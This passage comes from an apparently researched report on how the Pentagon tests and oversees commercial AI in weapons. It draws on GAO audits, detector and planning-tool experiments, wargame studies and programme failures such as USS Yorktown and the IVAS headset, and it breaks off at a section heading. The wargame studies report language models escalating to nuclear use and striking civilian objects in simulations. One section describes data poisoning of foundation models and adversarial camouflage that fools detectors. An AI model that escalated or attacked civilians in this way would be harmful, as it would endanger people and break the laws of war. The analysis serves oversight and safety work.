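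The rank of the staff who were lost may matter as well as their number. The deputy directors who lost their posts belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, and ranked roughly equal to a two-star general. Action officers now do the deputies' work in addition to their own. Because they are lower in rank, they may find it harder to tell a general that his programme needs more testing. DOT&E's director told GAO that he is trying to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts.

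In November 2025, Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in combat. The trade makes sense when a unit needs a drone now and the purchase might run late or over budget. It makes less sense for operational testing, because the faults that such tests catch would otherwise appear in combat.

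### Fast-track programmes

Weapons that use commercial technology often reach the military through fast procurement routes such as the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created so that the Pentagon could prototype and field weapons within five years. This route skips many steps of a traditional programme. By law, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, must approve the operational test plans of major defence programmes, but its formal mandate does not mention the middle tier. In fiscal 2024, it received $10.6 million to expand its work on middle-tier programmes. By February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts.

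GAO reported that action officers worry the armed services could choose the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. It did not say that any service had done so. A small office should concentrate on the programmes that could do the most harm, so a low percentage is not in itself a failure. But nobody can judge from the percentage alone whether the office picked the right 15.

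GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the Pentagon was using the middle tier more, and that some programmes had entered it with technology that needed more time. According to figures quoted by Inkstick, a foreign policy and security publication, 18 of 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Eight of them appear to still be on the route, and seven of those eight still have immature technologies. The seven-of-eight figure may overstate the problem, because programmes whose technology matured could already have moved on.

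The Pentagon plans to spend more than $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes, according to Army Times (2026). These are big weapons projects, and most of the money has little to do with cheap drones or chatbots. The finding could even favour commercial products, since a computing board that millions of customers use is more mature than one a contractor has yet to design, but maturity depends on the use. A detector that works well in a car park is immature as a weapon component until somebody has shown that it works from a moving drone at dusk.

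Starting with immature technology also tends to leave less time for testing, as in the earlier example of the 24-month programme, because the five-year goal stays fixed when development overruns. GAO recommends requiring mature technology before a programme starts, which would preserve testing time without changing the delivery date.

### Whether tests cause the delays

Officials who want less test oversight usually argue that testing delays weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) offers some support for this, since programmes often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay, but it draws a different conclusion. According to GAO, many of these programmes began with unrealistic plans, including optimistic guesses about test results. When the guesses turn out to be wrong, costs rise and schedules slip. Skipping those tests would let a programme keep its delivery date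 but leave the fault in the weapon.

GAO nevertheless found many problems with how the Pentagon tests. In an audit from August 2023 to December 2025, it compared the written test policies of the department and the armed services with four practices it had seen at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in short, repeated rounds, collect user feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product that engineers keep up to date. The auditors also visited three test organisations and read documents from eight weapons programmes.

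The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for traditional weapons programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, largely did not. Under those policies, testers tend to arrive late and report problems that are expensive to fix. GAO wants them involved while the programme is still choosing how to buy.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and refused one. The Navy refused the recommendation to write continuous user feedback into its test strategies, replying that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators and testers, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

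This audit examined written policy, so it can't show how well any particular weapon was tested. It also predates the effects of Hegseth's November 2025 memorandum, which ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft before the memorandum came out and did not assess the order. Both documents call for faster testing. GAO's approach is to involve testers earlier, which takes more of their time at the start, but DOT&E now has fewer staff to do this.

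Commercial AI makes one of GAO's four practices harder to follow. The auditors want government testers to have the digital twin and linked design records that the contractor uses. The Pentagon can require this in a contract for a custom aircraft, but the maker of a closed model has no reason to give comparable records to a customer that provides little of its income. Testers therefore have to build their own simulations around a component they can't inspect. The other three practices suit commercial AI because its makers already update their products in short cycles.

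### What ten officials said about their AI projects

GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, is about AI directly. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets of "responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the four largest armed services, Special Operations Command and several intelligence and support agencies, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

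EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Finding risks is the first step in MIL-STD-882, so the six offices' findings aren't necessarily bad news. The other four answers need more explanation, because a team may have looked carefully and found nothing, or its project may have been too new for anyone to have looked, as Czyz said some were.

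Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Their projects may still have had safety requirements. The tenets cover verification and real-time monitoring, but also cooperation with allies and shared international norms, and a detector can have a strict accuracy requirement that nobody linked to the tenets. Without the text of the requirements, a reader cannot tell whether a project had no safety requirements or described them in other terms.

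The answers about monitoring are more useful. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and the other three did not know. There may be a plan they had not heard of. But monitoring after delivery needs a budget and a named person, and if the official who speaks for the project can't name either, the work could easily go undone. In a commercial product that changes often, monitoring is also the main way to learn that an update has made something worse.

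Other answers were more encouraging. All ten parts of the department had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

GAO cautions that ten cases are too few to establish how common any of this is. The department reported 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. If the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. But GAO chose one project from each part of the department, regardless of how many projects that part had, so even this range may be wrong.

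Three counterexamples in a sample of ten projects would be enough to disprove a claim that all Pentagon AI teams know who will monitor their systems. The survey doesn't show whether projects with commercial models do worse than custom ones. It also can't show the effect of the January 2026 AI strategy, because officials responded between June and August 2025. GAO updated its project summaries with information up to March 2026, and some teams may have made progress since they answered.

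One survey response concerns commercial AI in particular. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a web article that summarises the survey. This is one response about one project, but it matches the problem that secret training data causes for integrators. The Marine Corps complained that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous uses of AI are planned.

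### Who is left to help them

The Chief Digital and AI Office has a Responsible AI Division that is supposed to give such teams guidance and tools. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three. Officials said the office was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganised, after the Pentagon moved it in August 2025 from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. The move put the office one level further from the top of the department, but under the official who sets policy for developmental testing, which could help if the two staffs work together.

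The division's 2022 implementation plan contained 64 tasks, 29 of which were unfinished in April 2026. That number is a poor measure of how much work remains, because a training course and a new test method each count as one task. At least some of the vacancies predate the January strategy, since the division had been authorised to hire since 2023.

The Pentagon AI oversight office's working council, where the armed services compare problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that the staff were busy with a toolkit for generative AI and with risk-management guidance for the whole government, both of which are safety work. The team of three had to choose between these projects and the meetings. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that the council could have helped with, and the council still has no charter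 that says how often it must meet, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and to address the staff shortage. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published its review. An older case suggests that agreement can take a long time to produce results. GAO had recommended that the department define its AI workforce and identify who belongs to it. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but warned that it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no update. Until the Pentagon finishes that work, it will be hard to tell how many people it has who can test AI, or how many more it needs.

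Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as AI that works in operations. On that view, the seven vacancies harm reliability as well as ethics. His point holds for tests and monitoring, which help a commander judge how far to trust a system. It is weaker for other parts of the programme, such as promoting international norms, which can be worthwhile without making a detector more accurate. According to GAO, responsible AI under the January strategy now also includes using models free of vendor restrictions on lawful military applications. A division that follows this definition could spend its time removing restrictions and do little to reduce error rates.

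### Buying AI without enough experts

Of the official reviews, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) bears most directly on the purchase of commercial AI but gets the least attention, perhaps because three of the four agencies in it are civilian. It covers 13 purchases by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) reports that officials said they had too few technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate vendors' proposals and judge how well an AI system performs.

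Some purchases began when a vendor offered a capability before the agency had written down a need. Buyers can find useful products this way, but an agency that hasn't decided what a system must do has no standard to test it against, and without a data scientist it may adopt the vendor's measure of success. For example, a company might advertise that its detector is right 95 percent of the time, when the army needs to know how often it marks a civilian vehicle as a truck.

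GAO also urged the four agencies to collect and share what they learn from buying AI, and all four agreed. Sharing these lessons takes little effort and would improve safety. If one office negotiates a clause that gives it 30 days' notice before a model changes, other offices could reuse it. However, the sample is small and mixes weapons buyers with agencies that process benefit claims, so it shows that the shortage exists in government but not how severe it is in weapons programmes.

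### What Congress has required

Congress has added duties for AI while the Pentagon has been cutting test staff. The duties in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, mostly concern security. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on protecting AI systems against threats such as tampered models, stolen models, hidden instructions in a model's input, and attacks through suppliers. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI to prevent anyone from corrupting or manipulating it. The Pentagon then had to review its practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

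These rules suit commercial AI well in one respect, because a military that buys a public model also inherits any changes an attacker made to it before the sale. But they do little to catch ordinary mistakes, and the same is true of the supplier checks in the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026.

Section 1533 of the same act comes closer to addressing reliability. It requires a cross-department team to write a common framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, including their performance and how to test them. Under the 30-day rule in the January strategy, vendors could release several generations of models to military users before then.

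Congress has had less success in getting information about DOT&E. An instruction attached to the 2026 appropriations act gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. The office had not sent the report by May 2026, though by June it was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June review, but it asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes. That change would cover AI weapons on this fast route, regardless of how they are described in the contract. It would also increase the workload for the office's 45 posts unless Congress funded additional ones.

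The Pentagon has taken some steps to strengthen AI evaluation and oversight. In March 2026 it put out a request for an AI evaluation system. Its AI office is also trying out policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI projects with existing rules to find gaps and problems with safety or performance. Automated evaluation could help most with checking whether a new version of a model still does what the old one did, which the 30-day rule makes urgent. A computer can run 10,000 stored images through a new detector overnight, but people still have to collect the images, notice gaps such as a lack of images taken in low sun, and decide how many mistakes are too many. The test offices are short of people to do this work.

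## Controlled tests: how commercial models and detectors perform on military tasks

Experiments can measure how often a model gets a military task wrong, which auditors cannot do by counting testers and reading plans. In published experiments, object detectors lost much of their accuracy when the target, the weather or the camera angle changed, and language models often gave different answers to the same question. In one US Air Force experiment, however, a company's planning tool did far better than military staff. Most of these experiments tested a component by itself, so they measure the errors that an integrator has to guard against but are weaker evidence about finished weapons.

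### Camouflage, camera angle and weather

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) built a detector much as an integrator would. Most of them work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence branch. They used 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle to retrain GroundingDINO, a public detector already trained on four large image collections. They then tested it on seven of those kinds, using 190 photographs of vehicles in plain view and 303 of vehicles under camouflage. The camouflage was foliage, netting or a multi-spectral covering, which hides a vehicle from thermal sensors as well as ordinary cameras.

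The detector did much worse on the camouflaged vehicles, so the researchers tried to fix this without collecting more photographs. They used Qwen Image Edit, a public image-editing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to add camouflage to copies of the training pictures. For comparison, they also covered parts of the pictures with black bars. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 based on how well it finds vehicles, names their types and draws tight rectangles around them. The score is not the percentage of vehicles identified.

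| Vehicles in the test | Trained on plain vehicles only | Black bars added | Synthetic camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |

Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by about 30 points. Training with synthetic camouflage recovered 13 of them without hurting performance on plain vehicles. Even the black bars recovered 6, so part of the benefit came simply from training on half-hidden vehicles. This is good news for integrators, because a free commercial tool recovered almost half the loss.

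Neither method helped with multi-spectral camouflage, and both may have made the detector slightly worse at it. Qwen's training data probably included few pictures of this military product. When the researchers trained Qwen on 14 pairs of examples and used more pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, its score on that type rose to 79.8, but its score for all camouflage fell from 69.9 to 64.9. An army that retrains its detector for one enemy's camouflage may therefore make it worse at detecting another's.

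The test leaves out much of what makes detection from a drone hard. The photographs are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find and the hard part was telling similar types apart. That matters to an army that owns Leopard 2 tanks and fights T-90s. But all 15 types are military, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would label a tractor as a tank. The researchers also tested only one detector, and some combinations of vehicle and camouflage had few pictures.

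An older Air Force trial suggests that camera angle matters too. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. Testers then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. It was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. HotHardware describes the missile as surface-to-air, but *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes it as surface-to-surface. The figures come from a general's remarks, and the testers changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it is unclear which change reduced accuracy more.

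The gap between confidence and accuracy is the more useful result for designing a safety layer. The hypothetical strike drone ignores detections with confidence scores below 0.6. If a program is about 90 percent confident but gets three out of four answers wrong, most of its mistakes would pass that filter.

Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Army's Maven system did so about 60 percent of the time and 30 percent in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures that The Kyiv Independent quotes. Air Force Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data but describes them as accuracy on "objects", with the drop occurring in bad weather or poor visibility generally. Neither outlet gives the soldiers' score in snow, which would probably also be lower, so the size of Maven's disadvantage in those conditions is unknown.

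Those numbers may also be out of date. Air Force Times still uses them to describe Maven, but the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much to develop the system, kept revising it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps tested each version in exercises that started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers therefore tested this commercial product repeatedly in fairly realistic conditions, although the corps was testing a system it had helped to build.

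Civilian research offers limited help in judging how detectors perform in bad weather. Carmakers have strong reasons to study the problem, yet *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) still calls the robustness of modern detectors "insufficiently characterised". Real test images are scarce, and one standard fog set has only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If each image showed one vehicle and a detector found 60 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. A vendor can therefore have little evidence to give an army about how even a well-tested civilian detector performs in fog.

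### Planning tools against military staff

Commercial firms did better in DASH, a series of Air Force experiments in 2025. Companies' AI tools and military staff worked on the same planning problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

In the second round, the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. But the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as the staff. Both accounts can be true if the staff also wrote plans that would have failed.

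The companies had two weeks to build their tools, which Claude said was too little time to include all the checks. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid plans from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The errors hurt nobody in this experiment, and Claude expected a real system to take longer to build.

The third round produced the most favourable result for AI. The best tool produced viable plans 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for American, British and Canadian staff, who took about 19 minutes to write theirs (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The organisers watched for hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) and saw none.

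Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered the material under pressure, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

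The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers the staff in general. A buyer who had to pick a tool before the experiment might have picked a worse one. Still, the gap is large, and people in war are often overloaded and facing unfamiliar problems. The experiment supports using such tools for narrow tasks with clean, verified data. It is weaker evidence for using them in a headquarters where reports conflict and the enemy plants false ones. The simulation also could not fully include weather effects, so the organisers had to add them by hand.

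### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models would choose to strike, which is a separate question from how they plan a given strike. The models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the better ones.

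*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

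Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's behavior in particular. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. But Payne built the deadlines into particular crisis scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found less escalation when models were asked single questions. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios with many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

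Counting games instead of answers explains only part of the contrast. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a 28 percent chance per game (1 − 0.98^16), still far below what Payne observed. His models also faced an opponent who might betray them, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged force. The single questions are closer to an officer asking a chatbot for advice, while Payne's games would be closer to an AI agent managing a campaign over several weeks.

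It is hard to tell whether newer models do better than those of 2024, because the studies used different games and scores. The newer models Payne tested clearly still escalated, and vendors have since replaced those too.

Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for a military user than how aggressive the answers are on average. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could type the same question into the same system and receive very different advice. The researchers used a setting that allows a lot of randomness, so the answers would probably be more consistent with a lower setting.

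Models' answers also varied by country, with nuclear options chosen in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the benchmark has no correct answers or human answers for comparison. A 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues did include national-security experts, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Scale AI sells Defense Llama to the military, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how unstable such models are.

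*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would strike in 90 simulated conflicts. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. A buyer who compares vendors only on price and speed may therefore choose a model that attacks civilian objects more often.

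The models also chose actions that caused more simulated civilian harm as a conflict went on. Drinkall gave each action a simulated casualty value, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a short test would miss. Drinkall tested unmodified models that are now fairly old, and doesn't claim to predict how military versions behave. Scale AI's retraining of Llama, for example, could have made Defense Llama better or worse at choosing targets.

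### Flaws that spread through shared components

A military that adopts a public model also adopts any flaws that others introduced into it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, consider this a reason to keep commercial foundation models out of military systems. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text and images from the internet, where an attacker can plant harmful examples, a technique called data poisoning. Somebody could also tamper with a finished model before others download it. Workers who rate a model's answers during training can damage it too, deliberately or carelessly. Every system built on the model may inherit the flaw, and testers may miss it if the model misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

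Military engineering guards against this with traceability, a record of how a product was made and where its parts came from. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models lack such a record for their data and human labour. The camouflage experiment at TNO shows that even a small project can have many sources to trace. Its detector started from four public image collections, and Alibaba's model produced some of the training pictures. GroundingDINO itself then drew the rectangles on those pictures, and the researchers checked them by eye. A systematic error in GroundingDINO could have entered both the detector and the material used to retrain it, though there is no sign of tampering.

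Experiments with deceptive paint patterns give indirect evidence that detectors share weaknesses. The patterns make a vehicle hard for a detector to recognise, although a person can still see it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used image-editing software to place patterned vehicles in five new backgrounds, with different weather and seasons, and the patterns still worked. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns on several types of detector and in a real-world setting, and notes that distance, fog and rain can weaken the effect by hiding details. An enemy can easily do this kind of research too, by downloading the same public detector that an integrator started from.

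These experiments concern deceiving a healthy model, which is a different problem from poisoning one through its training data. Khlaaf and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that attackers can get harmful examples into internet-scale training data. They ran no experiments themselves and describe no weapon that failed because of poisoning. The danger is plausible, and it is serious because one success could affect many systems, but its likelihood is unknown.

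Their remedy is also expensive. They want governments to assess whether militaries could build foundation models without commercial sources, but they concede that such models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. In 2024 they quoted the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. The Pentagon has since put commercial models on its classified networks. One security advantage of a shared component is that a flaw discovered by any user can be fixed for everyone, if the vendor issues a correction and the armies install it.

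### How much the added layers help

The easiest safety layer to add to a language model is a better instruction. Elbaum and Panter reran the 2024 crisis game with Mistral-7B, a small public model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for a peaceful one to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version ten times. The basic model averaged 6.37 points per country. When they told it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, the average fell 57 percent, to 2.76. An instruction to balance goals against risks cut the basic model's average by 28 percent, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 percent. Lowering the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by up to 48 percent.

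Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a crude addition of fewer than 50 words can make a large difference, and that some alarming results came from careless setups. But they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave way to an invader would have scored well.

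An instruction is also a weak safeguard because nothing else stops the action if the model doesn't follow it, whereas a runtime monitor would still work. Other wording can push a model in the opposite direction. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices rose by 8 points, though five of the eight models showed no significant change.

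Their data also suggest that staff could catch some unstable advice with another simple layer, by putting each question to the model five times and sending any split answers to a person. With DeepSeek, 78 percent of the nuclear answers came from questions on which its runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options, so the check would flag most of them. It would help less with Gemini, because repetition does not expose an error that a model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

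Civilian engineers are testing safety layers that can be added to a detector without changing its model. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather. The thresholds guarantee a limit on the share of objects the detector misses, and the paper reports the resulting increase in false alarms. This suits a car, for which missing a pedestrian is the worst error. For a strike drone, an integrator would have to limit false alarms instead, so the drone would attack fewer trucks in bad weather.

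The Maven figures give a rough estimate of how many tanks an army would identify if it fired only when a soldier and a detector agreed. If their errors are independent, both would identify about 50 percent of tanks (0.84 × 0.60). In snow, that drops to 25 percent, even if the soldiers' accuracy doesn't change. The number of mistaken strikes this would prevent is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often each mistakes something else for a tank and whether they mistake the same objects. Adding a second sensor raises the same questions. A thermal camera would help against foliage if the engine's heat still showed, but multi-spectral camouflage hides vehicles from thermal cameras too.

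Air Force leaders count on people to catch the software's errors. Luke Cropsey, a general in charge of the service's battle-network programmes, argued that operators can still judge whether an answer looks right if the military limits AI to narrow uses, but he gave no measurements to support this (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). In the third round of DASH, people got about half of their own plans wrong when the problems were unfamiliar, which suggests that checking the software will be hardest where staff most need it.

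The speed of the tools makes their output harder to check. In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of one company's solutions were valid, as in the case that needed an adjustment, about 1,800 were not. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours. In a real operation, staff would read only the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the quality of their check would depend partly on that ranking.

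## Programme histories: commercial technology that failed in military trials

Experiments mostly test one component at a time, while trials with troops show what happens once an integrator has built commercial products into a ship, a headset or a command network. In five American cases between 1997 and 2026, the results were poor enough to make the news. The ship and the headset contained little AI, but the armed forces bought their components for much the same reasons as they now buy AI, and left out some of the same safety work.

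### USS Yorktown

In the mid-1990s the US Navy used the cruiser USS Yorktown to test whether it could run its ships with fewer sailors. It installed ordinary PCs with Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0, an operating system widely used in offices, to help run the bridge, monitor the engines and manage damage control. The Navy cut the crew by about 10 percent and saved more than $2.8 million a year, according to Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998).

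The software that monitored and controlled the engines was not a COTS product. The Canadian company CAE developed it under a Navy contract in the early 1990s, for a custom computer. CAE later moved the sailors' screens to Windows NT, as the Navy required, but left the control code almost unchanged (Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998)).

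On 21 September 1997, off the coast of Virginia, the control software on the USS Yorktown failed to show that a fuel valve was closed. A petty officer tried to correct the reading by typing a zero into a database. A program tried to divide by the zero, the database overflowed, and the ship's network crashed, along with the 27 terminals that ran the control software. The ship lost propulsion and drifted for about two hours and 45 minutes, according to the fleet. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced such systems for the Navy, said the ship had to be towed in and needed two days of repairs, but its captain said it reached port under its own power.

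DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT. Ron Redman, a technical official in the Navy office responsible for such cruisers, didn't go that far, but he said that NT had caused other shutdowns on the ship and that he would have preferred Unix, an older operating system. The Navy blamed human error, according to Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), and CAE said that NT had played no part. The published facts don't settle the dispute. A good operating system should keep other programs running when one divides by zero, but all 27 terminals ran the same CAE software, so if they also shared the bad data, each could have crashed under any operating system. CAE also said that newer versions of its software would have prevented the crash, which suggests that the software was at least partly at fault.

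Either way, the ship lacked an input check to reject the zero. Commander Richard Rushton, the Yorktown's captain for most of the project, said the Navy had deliberately left out such checks until the installation was complete. CAE would typically have taken about three years, but it finished in eight months to meet the ship's deployment date and skipped its normal formal testing and certification. The ship also had no backup system. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a safety layer being omitted to meet a deadline, and the layer would have been inexpensive.

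The Navy had also tested the system without finding the problem. Its operational testers assessed the ship in March 1997, found no major deficiencies and recommended the technology for other ships. After the failure, the Navy taught the crew to replace a zero with another number and restart the network. In October 1997 the fleet's commander approved a final report on the project that did not mention the crash. The Navy's chief information officer opened an inquiry the following year, according to Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), and Redman said that future ships would have backups. The Navy kept its plan to install similar technology on all its cruisers of the same type.

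### The augmented-reality headset

In 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft an "other transaction" agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that displays tactical information in a soldier's line of sight. Microsoft planned to adapt its HoloLens 2 headset for combat, according to Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye's Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging*. The military version had to fit on a helmet and work in the dark, requirements that few office users have.

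Those added demands caused much of the trouble. In 2022 tests, soldiers hit fewer targets, and more slowly, with the headsets than with their existing equipment. Some felt disoriented or suffered headaches, neck strain and motion sickness (Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). Toh and Gledhill cite a congressman who said that a majority reported at least one physical impairment.

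Army testers surveyed soldiers about the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) headset and changed its design in response, but programme officials never defined the minimum level of user acceptance it had to reach. They could have required, for example, that 80 percent of soldiers prefer it to their old goggles. Without such a threshold, no survey result could automatically stop the purchase. Army policy did not require a threshold, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. The Army called that claim "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*.

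The Army then bought nearly 10,000 headsets of versions 1.0 and 1.1. According to Army Times (2026), GAO found that the Army had gone into production with little evidence from realistic tests and, after complaints about version 1.0, ran no operational tests of version 1.1. The headsets are now going into storage. Testing kept them out of combat, but the Army had already paid for them when it decided not to field them.

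Toh and Gledhill put the cost at $1.5 billion in October 2025. By June 2026, GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general put it at about $1.8 billion, or more than $170,000 for each headset produced, including development. The Army received just over 400 prototypes of the last version, 1.2. It says they fixed the reliability and low-light problems well enough but cost too much to mass-produce. GAO says they did not adequately fix what users had complained about.

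Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft in 2025, and the Army has since started a successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. The start-up Rivet and Elbit America are also developing headsets for it (Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*). The Army plans to assess Anduril's prototypes continuously with soldiers, as GAO recommends. Anduril expects to supply hundreds of improved prototypes for tests from early 2027, and the Army could reduce the number of suppliers in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*.

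### Security gaps in the Army's command network

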